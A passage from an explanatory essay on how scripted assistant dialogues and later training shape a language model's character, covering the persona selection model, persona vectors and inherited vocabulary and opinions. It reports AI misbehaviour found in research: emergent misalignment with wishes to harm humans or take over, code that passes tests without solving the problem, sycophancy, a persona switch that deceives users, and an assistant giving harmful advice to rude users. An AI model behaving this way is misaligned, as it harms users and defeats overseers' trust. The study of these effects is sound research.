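Other teams planned the confusion in advance. For *doc2dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of dialogues about government services, software generated an outline that specified who spoke next, which passage of a document they relied on, and whether they asked or answered. The paper reports that the agent asks a question in 7,927 of 62,042 turns, about 13%, because the outlines call for it. The team also tried giving each writer only one role, and found that writers who played both produced more coherent dialogues in less time. *Doc2Bot* (2022), a similar project, encouraged writers playing the user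 to ask questions too vague to make clear what they wanted. The same writer then played the system and either answered or asked for clarification.

A user in these dialogues may be confused only because the plan calls for it. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, had two simple programs produce an outline, which a crowd worker reworded into natural English. In their sample, the assistant asks which theatre, film, time and number of tickets the user would like. The outline requires the user not to understand, so the worker wrote, "Sorry, I didn't understand. Could you repeat that?" The question was not difficult, and the assistant asks for the same details again in a different order.

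Disagreement seems to come more easily. Krause and colleagues were struck by how often Edinburgh's writers gave their two speakers different opinions without being told to. In one self-dialogue about football, the first speaker doubts that the New England Patriots will have the season's best record, because Tom Brady is getting old. The second replies that Brady has just won the Super Bowl. The first then picks the Seattle Seahawks and defends the choice by listing their rivals' weaknesses, until the second accepts that Seattle "should have a great record". In another, a speaker who thinks Ed Sheeran is overrated ends up asking to borrow the album.

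These are real arguments, with reasons on both sides, so a single author can write disagreement. Both end with one speaker persuaded, but two examples are too few to show how often that happens. The speakers in the quarrel about the Packers' titles know different things, whereas the two fans in the football argument weigh the same facts differently, and neither has to discover what the other is talking about.

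People in conversation also adapt to each other without noticing. Someone whose partner has just used a preposition, for instance, becomes more likely to use one in reply. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, tested whether scriptwriters reproduce this when they invent both speakers. For each of nine families of small words, such as articles and prepositions, they calculated

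$$P(\text{word in reply} \mid \text{word in previous line}) - P(\text{word in reply})$$

For example, if a character used prepositions in 50% of all replies to another character but in 55% of replies to lines that contained one, the score would be 0.05. Across about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films, the average score was above zero for all nine word families. Scriptwriters make their characters echo each other, although few of them seem to know that people do this. Real Twitter users scored higher on all nine. The difference may be partly due to the polish of film dialogue or to habits particular to Twitter, but it suggests that an invented speaker responds to the other a little less than a real one would.

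### Knowing what the user meant

Requests for clarification are a normal part of talk. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found that listeners in all 12 languages it studied frequently signal a problem so that the speaker can fix it. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) compared four collections of spoken dialogue in which requests for clarification made up 3% to 7% of turns. At those rates, a 20-message conversation would contain about one.

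The lowest rate came from general talk in meetings, and the highest from a video game in which one player had a map and a list of tasks and directed a second player who had neither. When told to put something in cabinet nine, the second player answers, "yeah they're not numbered". Benotti and Blackburn think this unequal knowledge is one of six features of the game that encouraged questions, though four collections are too few to separate their effects.

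Neither the Edinburgh team nor Google counted clarification requests in its self-dialogues, so their work doesn't show how many are missing. At least one appears in the Edinburgh team's showcase example, where one speaker names *Beauty and the Beast* as a favourite film, the other asks "The new one?", and the first replies, "No, the cartoon." The writer evidently remembered that two films share the title. To write a question like that, people have to notice that their own sentence is ambiguous, and they are probably bad at this because they already know what they meant.

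Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, asked 205 people to write both sides of conversations with an ideal assistant in a smart home. Most imagined one that was proactive and already knew things about the user. This partly reflects what people want, since the task asked them to imagine a perfect assistant in long-term use. But writing both sides also makes it easy to create such an assistant. One scenario told participants that they had an important meeting the next morning and tended to oversleep, so they could have the assistant suggest an extra alarm without the user mentioning either fact.

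However well they write, someone who writes both sides of a dialogue chooses each reply knowing what the user meant, whereas a second person would have only the user's words. The transcript leaves out what the user meant, so a model trained on it learns to answer from the words alone as confidently as someone who knew what they meant. OpenAI noticed the same mismatch with facts, where the trainer may know something that the model doesn't. Here the missing knowledge is about the user, which may be one reason trained models seldom ask for clarification.

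A second person has to interpret a request they didn't write. Suppose a trainer writing both sides types "Can you make this shorter?" above a cover letter, thinking of a one-page limit, and then writes a reply that cuts the letter to a page. A colleague who saw only the request might have trimmed a few sentences, and the trainer would have had to write back to explain the limit. Paying a second person doesn't supply a real user, however. Serban and colleagues point out that people hired to talk to a system may not share the intentions of its eventual users, and Shah and colleagues complain that crowd workers sometimes give all their requirements in a single message.

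## How training on the assistant's lines produces a character

Few messages from real users match any in the training dialogues. The assistant still answers in a fairly consistent manner, even on subjects that no trainer covered, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of replies. One account is that it learned what sort of character would give those replies.

### The persona selection model

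Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model and credit the idea to several earlier writers. In pretraining, a model learns to continue many kinds of text. Suppose that in one story, Linda asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story, the model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of novels, interviews and forum arguments, so pretraining leaves the model able to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters, including robots. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and adjusts its traits.

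The account gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. Training on a reply $y$ to a user's message $x$ should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message, including on unrelated subjects.

A developer might want the assistant to keep its system message confidential. Trainers could write a reply in which the assistant claims not to know of any such message, or one in which it says it can't share the contents. Both replies keep the message confidential, but the first is what a character willing to lie would say, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the early Anthropic dialogue in which the assistant says its memory is hazy and then gives an exact election result would teach a model that the assistant feigns modesty, as well as teaching it facts about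 Bangladesh.

### An example with two characters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, makes the reasoning more exact. Suppose pretraining leaves only two candidates for the Assistant, one careful ($C$) and one eager to please ($E$), at even odds. After training on the reply $y$ to the conversation $x$, the odds become

$$\frac{P(E \mid x, y)}{P(C \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, E)}{P(y \mid x, C)}$$

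The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how likely each character would be to give that reply. Only the reply counts as evidence, since the conversation before it is taken as given, as it is under loss masking.

Suppose a trainer writes the earlier exchange about Peru, in which the assistant changes its answer from Lima to Cusco. Suppose the careful character would do this with probability 0.02 and the eager one with probability 0.2. The eager character is 10 times as likely to do it, so the odds in favor of that character move from 1:1 to 10:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 0.2/0.22, or about 91%. The table adds two other replies, also with invented probabilities. Each row starts from even odds.

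| Reply in the training data | Probability if careful | Probability if eager to please | Chance of the eager character afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives way to a wrong objection | 0.02 | 0.20 | 91% |
| keeps to the right answer | 0.98 | 0.80 | 45% |
| answers a question nobody disputes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |

A reply that both characters would probably give is weak evidence of which one is speaking. Both normally keep to the right answer, so it takes eleven or twelve replies that do so to offset one that abandons it. A few careless examples could therefore do damage that takes many more sound examples to repair.

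If nobody objects in a dialogue and the replies are otherwise neutral, the dialogue is equally likely under both characters, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Training on ten thousand conversations in which the user asks a question, gets an answer and says thank you therefore leaves the two characters as likely as they were after pretraining. But if the trainer has the assistant open by praising every question, the eager character becomes more likely, even though no one has disagreed about anything.

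SFT changes the model's parameters in small steps, often going over the same examples several times, rather than carrying out this calculation. The model also has far more than two characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. The example is still useful for seeing which dialogues could matter.

### What the scripts leave open

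The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes three adjectives Anthropic used in 2021, "helpful, honest, and harmless", as arguably the first public specification of an assistant's character. A year later, Anthropic's main paper on preference training optimised for only two of them.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that this left most of the character blank. Jan summarizes the argument in *Jan's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. When developers first had a base model continue a transcript of a helpful AI assistant, its training data contained no examples of one, because none existed. The instructions and training examples constrained the character only lightly, so the model had to fill in the rest. People then wrote about how assistants behaved, and later models learned what an assistant is like from that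 writing in their training data.

The essay is about cases like the rows in the two-character example where the likelihood ratio is 1. When the scripted replies fit several characters equally well, the result depends on the probabilities the model already assigned to each character. For an AI assistant, those probabilities came largely from science fiction and, later, from news about chatbots.

Some of the behaviour Marks and colleagues collected looks like this kind of guessing. They started a reply by Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI going wrong, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded an interest in them. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer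 it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Most shopkeepers in the training data have bodies, and no one had specified that the character lacked one in that situation.

The most disputed claim in nostalgebraist's essay is that published warnings about dangerous AI might help to create it, because future models learn from them how AI behaves. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly everything else in the essay but thought this effect was small. He imagined a good persona and a bad one, and guessed that more discussion of misalignment might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits. Two bits would multiply the odds of the bad persona over the good one by four. He argued that later training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure than that.

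The single surrender over Cusco, at a factor of ten, provides about 3.3 bits of evidence, enough to outweigh Hubinger's two. His argument is therefore convincing for any trait that the training examples are informative about. It is much weaker for other traits, because even a large number of uninformative examples provides no evidence. Some evidence indicates that the earlier beliefs survive. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

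Other replies questioned the calculation. Vivek Hebbar worried that training might be "extremely non-Bayesian", with early biases that stick despite later pressure, and thought Hubinger's argument reduced the concern by a factor of two at best. Jan Kulveit suggested that heavy training could entrench something unpleasant, such as a persona that has learned to live under surveillance and to doublethink. Chris Leong pointed out that the blank is smaller now because companies put much more effort into detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Richard Ngo doubted that any of this is peculiar to AI, since a child may also want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later.

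In his reply to nostalgebraist, Sam Marks wrote that even if developers filled the internet with stories about admirable AI, their training would probably still reward some bad behaviour by mistake, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. One remedy he mentioned was to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed. He thought this was "a bit crazy", but researchers have since found that a version of it works.

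### Broad changes from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had security holes. The model then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues use their rule to explain it. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, so training on such code makes malicious characters more likely, and those characters would also be hostile to humanity. Training on wrong answers to medical questions has a similar effect.

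The broad change needn't be sinister. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the late nineteenth century. The only connection between the bird names and the number of states is that a person who used those names would probably have lived when there were 38.

If this explanation is right, training on the same insecure code should do less harm when a good character would also have written it. Inoculation prompting applies this idea. Developers change the user's message to ask explicitly for insecure code and leave the reply unchanged, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages the child to act rather than to bully.

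Suppose the probability that the assistant is malicious starts at 1%. A malicious assistant would add a security hole to an ordinary program half the time, and a decent one would do so one time in a thousand. One such reply raises the probability that the assistant is malicious to about 83%. Now suppose the reply is the same, but the user asked for the hole, perhaps to teach a class on security. If both characters would comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%.

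This result shows that the invented user in a single-author dialogue affects what the model learns from the assistant's lines, even with masking. The refusal in Llama 2's brutal-roast example would suggest a more sensible character if the trainer had written a dangerous request for the user.

How far a trait spreads is easier to measure than to explain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic. Each training set covered one subject, such as medical advice, and the researchers then counted how often the trait appeared in answers on that subject and on others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, which gave a wide range of rates. Most of them fell near a single line for each pair of subjects:

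$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the rates on the trained subject and the new one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With invented values of $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would do so on the new subject 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the rate on the new subject would rise to 34%.

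The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison. For sycophancy it was close to $p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{trained}}$, so a model that learned to flatter people about their legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice spread less. Training only the last three layers of the network reduced its spread further but hardly affected sycophancy. These results give anyone writing demonstrations a reason to worry about flattery even if it appears in only one part of the data.

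These predictions have limits. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. When the trait spread from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The method also requires some measurements on the new subject before it can predict anything there. And every reply in the training data showed the trait, so the study did not test the effect of a few weak examples among thousands of good ones.

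### Traits inside the model

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model is drawing on characters it learned in pretraining, so they have looked at its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up correspond to directions in these activations. They called these directions persona vectors.

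To find the vector for a trait $\tau$, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then prompt it to show the opposite. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and fit the prompt. They average the activations over each group and subtract:

$$v_\tau = \bar{h}^{+}_\tau - \bar{h}^{-}_\tau$$

If the average activations were (3, 1) for the sycophantic answers and (1, 2) for the candid ones, the vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Real activations have thousands of components. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues stress that prompts and fine-tuning both move a model along the same directions, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects a character much as a prompt does. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, a shift towards a persona vector can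 predict the change in behaviour, and developers can use the vectors to monitor fine-tuning or to filter harmful examples out of the data.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that a "toxic persona" feature was more active in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Turning the feature up strengthened the bad behaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. In pretraining documents, the same feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuned model seems to have adopted a villainous character it had already learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict.

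Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when such directions appear. They used 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining and studied the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To suit a base model, they described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue a story in which he finds a neighbour's wallet.

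Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherently. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end, perhaps because being funny takes more skill than being cruel. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and two random directions in a space this large would have a value close to 0. The early vectors still changed the fully trained assistant's behaviour when the researchers added them to its activations. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

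This is good evidence that assistant training doesn't create these traits from nothing, but weaker evidence about which traits scripted dialogues select, because a model can have the same vector and rarely use it.

Anthropic described a study in which researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, recorded the activations for each role, and calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, evaluators, consultants and analysts were at one end of this direction, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans were at the other. The trained Assistant was at the consultants' end, so the researchers called the direction the Assistant Axis.

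A very similar axis already existed in the base models studied, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The writers of the first demonstrations may therefore have supplied little of the assistant's professional manner, because they had to write replies that a consultant might give, and the model could already represent a consultant.

In thousands of simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding but moved steadily away during therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B was sensibly cautious at first but later encouraged a simulated user's belief that he was awakening the AI's consciousness. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the model's activations could move along the axis, it stayed cautious. The same limit roughly halved the rate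 of harmful answers when a model was prompted to play a villain, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Early demonstrations were mostly short and practical, so they gave the model little guidance on how the Assistant should behave forty messages into a conversation about someone's personal crisis. That may be part of why the model drifts away from the Assistant character in such conversations. But the study didn't vary the training data, and emotional conversations could pull a model towards other characters even if its training had covered those conversations well.

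### Learning from human characters

In the experiments so far, the model trained on advice or code presented as the Assistant's own. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes what happens when the Assistant instead tells stories about other people. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one, usually of 500 to 1,000 words, in which one human character helps another. The AI assistant doesn't appear in the story.

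In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories. In 100 of them, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play the user in ordinary chats about medicine, cooking, home safety and other topics that the stories hadn't covered. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Models trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant trained on the full set was careful until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

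Preferences transferred even when the stories only implied them. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at reluctance by describing fingers that pause over the keys. Before training, Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time. This fell to 16% after training on stories in which the helper seemed to dislike spreadsheets, and rose to 66% after training on stories in which the helper seemed to like them. After training on neutral stories, it was 43%.

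The researchers also tested which characters' habits the assistant takes on. They mixed stories about helpful characters, who start talking about bees when someone says "don't", with stories about dismissive characters, who talk about crows instead. They then swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system message told it to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

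Some of the resemblances are harder to foresee. No one had trained the assistant to think of itself as a Yale graduate, yet helpers with a Yale sweatshirt or a Stanford mug passed on their habit to it 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious universities in otherwise identical stories.

These results are hard to reconcile with the persona selection model, as *Story Imprinting* acknowledges. An honest assistant can write a story about a saboteur, so by the rule about who would say $y$ in response to $x$, the story is weak evidence that the assistant is malicious. The request for a story should make the bad behaviour innocent, as the request does in inoculation prompting, but here the behaviour still transfers. There is also no familiar type of person who talks about bees on hearing "don't". The researchers suggest that the language model's internal state after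 someone insults a helpful character resembles its state after someone insults a helpful assistant, and that training attaches the same continuation to both.

The persona account might be extended to explain this. Besides learning what the Assistant is like, the model may be learning what helpful people in general are like and applying that to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report a related effect from an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The extended account makes fewer definite predictions, however, and nobody could have used it to predict the Yale sweatshirt.

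In one comparison that used stories for training, the assistant picked up the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the habit of the polite person asking for help about 20% of the time. A model trained on a whole story learns from both characters' lines. Training on whole dialogues without loss masking does much the same, so it might also pass some of the invented user's habits to the assistant. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't use chat data. The effect may also be weaker in practice, because tests that diluted the stories with other text gave mixed results.

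### Where personas may fall short

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, the model has some simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks.

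They illustrate this middle case with two imagined personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could turn Alice into a liar, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, the assistant as a whole would deceive its users, but an investigator who studied each character's honesty would find nothing wrong, because Alice would never be asked.

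Some evidence suggests that training affects more than the Assistant's lines. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message proposing a coin flip. Heads would mean a simple probability problem, and tails would mean a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the base model gave each side about even chances. The result of the flip appears in the user's message, so a model that only predicted what people write should have had no preference. The Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

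Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of behaviour that no persona explains. Unlike SFT, it doesn't need anyone to write the reply first, so a model can discover strategies that no trainer would have demonstrated. Networks with no pretraining, and so no human characters to imitate, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Whether this happens to language models depends on how much the training adds to what they could already do. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting results. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

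Jan made a stronger version of this objection to *the void*, arguing that later training, once short compared with pretraining, has been growing fast, and that enough reinforcement learning "actually creates new circuitry". On this view, an assistant recommends a restaurant using a mechanism for recommending restaurants, and no longer by predicting what a helpful AI would say.

nostalgebraist asked what evidence supported this, and pointed to emergent misalignment, where training on one bad habit changed the whole character instead of adding an isolated behaviour. Another example came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to show certain biases. Internal features that responded to descriptions of those biases also became active at the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, and they helped to cause the biased behaviour. The model apparently represented the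 biases as facts about the character who was about to speak. Garrett Baker, who also replied to Jan, thought that current methods for inspecting models can't yet settle the question.

In one of the few comparisons across training stages, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added their vectors to OLMo 3 after each step of its assistant training and measured how much each trait increased. After SFT, only the impolite vector had less effect than in the base model, which they link to the polite tone of the demonstrations. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after DPO, which penalises bad replies as well as teaching the model to copy good ones. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference.

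These figures measure how strongly a model responds when researchers push it towards a trait, not how often it shows the trait unprompted. Still, they suggest that polite scripts can make an assistant polite without doing much to stop it agreeing with everyone. The small effect of the last stage is also less reassuring than it looks, because that stage rewarded answers a program could check, and a correct proof earns the same reward whether the character who wrote it is modest or arrogant.

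## What the assistant takes over from its writers

If training selects a character to fit the scripts, the assistant may also pick up its writers' habits, such as their favourite words, their politics, or their confidence about things they happened to know. These habits are hard to trace because the people who wrote demonstrations often also ranked the model's replies, as OpenAI's labellers did. A labeller's taste in words can reach the model through either job, and comparing a base model with the finished assistant doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need checkpoints saved between the training stages, which few companies release.

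### Vocabulary

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian why ChatGPT uses the word "delve" so often. He wrote that African workers had trained the model on examples in their own English, and that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured the overuse by having GPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from summaries of real ones. The model used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 in published medical abstracts, 3.2 in a collection of scientific preprints and 0.5 in Wikipedia. It therefore used the word far more often than it had probably seen it in pretraining.

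The link to Nigeria is much weaker. Juzek and Ward searched a corpus of national varieties of English for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and no variety stood out. Most of the national samples have only about a million words, so the test could easily miss a difference in a word that occurs once or twice per million. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked a large corpus of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in Asian varieties such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

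However, the corpus contains news rather than business English, and it includes years when journalists could use ChatGPT. "Delve into" rose from at most 1.7 uses per million words before 2023 to 4.7 in 2023, so the national figures may partly reflect who adopted ChatGPT. The published facts about OpenAI's workforce also give Hern's theory little support. The largest groups among the InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans, though OpenAI hasn't said who wrote the dialogues for ChatGPT.

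Some people whose English resembles ChatGPT's attribute the resemblance to their schooling. When the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in a stranger's email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT existed. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the blogger marcusolang describes a client who asked for a proposal to be rewritten with "a more human touch". The blogger traces the style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary-school leaving exam. Pupils opened with a proverb, memorised lists of "wow words" and joined paragraphs with linking phrases, in a formal English that schools had inherited from the British Empire.

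On this account, Kenyan pupils and language models write alike because both learned from formal books, and annotators needn't have contributed anything. That is plausible for balanced sentences and linking phrases, but less so for "delves", which appeared more than fifty times as often in GPT-3.5's text as in the preprints.

Juzek and Ward suspected instead that the ratings caused the overuse. In their first experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

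The same researchers tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), using words taken from a comparison of two versions of Llama 3.2. When continuing medical abstracts, the base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the finished assistant used it 51 times. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts, each with one version rich in such words and one with few. They recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire raters, about 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

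That preference is small, but preference training can amplify a small bias that is consistent across many thousands of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show that the raters' dialect was responsible, because it had no comparison group in Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward point out that raters also tend to be young, and that someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. The direction of the preference also varied, with only 46.6% of ratings favouring the wordier version when it contained "nuanced".

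The two versions of Llama also differ by SFT as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward gave preference training the credit partly because nobody had shown that SFT causes overuse. Later work on intermediate checkpoints makes that assumption doubtful. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the habit arrived with SFT:

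| Checkpoint | "Serendipity" when asked for any word | Agreement with other models' favourite answer, 96 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 23% |
| After SFT | 14% | 54% |
| After DPO | 7% | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2% | 57% |

The last column covers questions such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of all answers were "oak". SFT caused most of the convergence there too, but this doesn't mean that human writers did. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and in the portion about using software tools, an artificial random-word generator returns it more often than any other word. When Parikh gave the base models about six popular answers to each question, they already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of cases, against 17% by chance. SFT seems to have narrowed the model's output to answers it was already more likely to give. One-word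 answers are also very different from prose, so the study doesn't show which training stage led GPT-3.5 to use "delve" so often.

Other verbal habits depend heavily on the company. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted four em dashes in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none from the finished assistant, whereas OpenAI's models used up to 14 per thousand words. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X, but Y". Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 times for people and less than 0.5 times for ten of twelve open checkpoints, most of which had been through SFT or DPO. These habits therefore come from something in particular companies' data or ratings rather than from assistant training as such, and those companies haven't published either the data or the ratings.

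### Opinions

The best-known study of whose views assistants express is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The score for one question is

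$$A = 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps that probability must move along the ordered options to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options. A model that always picks the first has to move half its probability by one step, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model that always picks the fourth scores 0.17.

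The table compares one of OpenAI's base models, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which had been through training on human feedback.

| Group of Americans | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

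Tuning made the model less like all four groups, but similarity fell least for liberals and the well-off. It fell for every group because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approving of Joe Biden, whereas even Democrats are divided on most questions.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups resembling the InstructGPT labellers, who were mostly young graduates. The models matched the opinions of older Americans poorly, and almost none of the labellers were over 65. The researchers warned against concluding that the labellers were the cause, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

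There are other reasons for doubt. The base models also matched the over-65s poorly, before any labeller had influenced them. Bangladeshis were one of the two largest nationalities in the labeller survey, yet Muslims were among the religious groups the tuned models did not resemble. Bangladeshi labellers may not have much in common with any group in an American poll, though. The comparison also covers all of OpenAI's tuning, so it can't show whether any influence came from the labellers' demonstrations or their rankings.

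Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the two stages by training Llama and Qwen base models themselves. They tested each checkpoint on 550 questions about contested subjects and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. For SFT they used either WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of model-generated instructions and answers. Training a Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly raised that probability, but it raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

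Preference training on two widely used datasets then made much less difference, although one method did raise support on climate change by 0.27. In most pairs, the better and worse replies took the same position and differed in length or tone, so the ratings contained little information about opinions. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs in which the two replies took opposite sides. When the supportive reply was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. An older reinforcement learning method, which penalises the model for moving away from its state after SFT, still changed almost nothing.

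If OpenAI's early comparisons resembled the standard datasets, the labellers' opinions would have reached the model mainly through the replies they wrote. This is a guess, because contractors wrote neither of the SFT sets in this study. ChatGPT wrote the replies in WildChat, so a model trained on them copies ChatGPT's neutrality.

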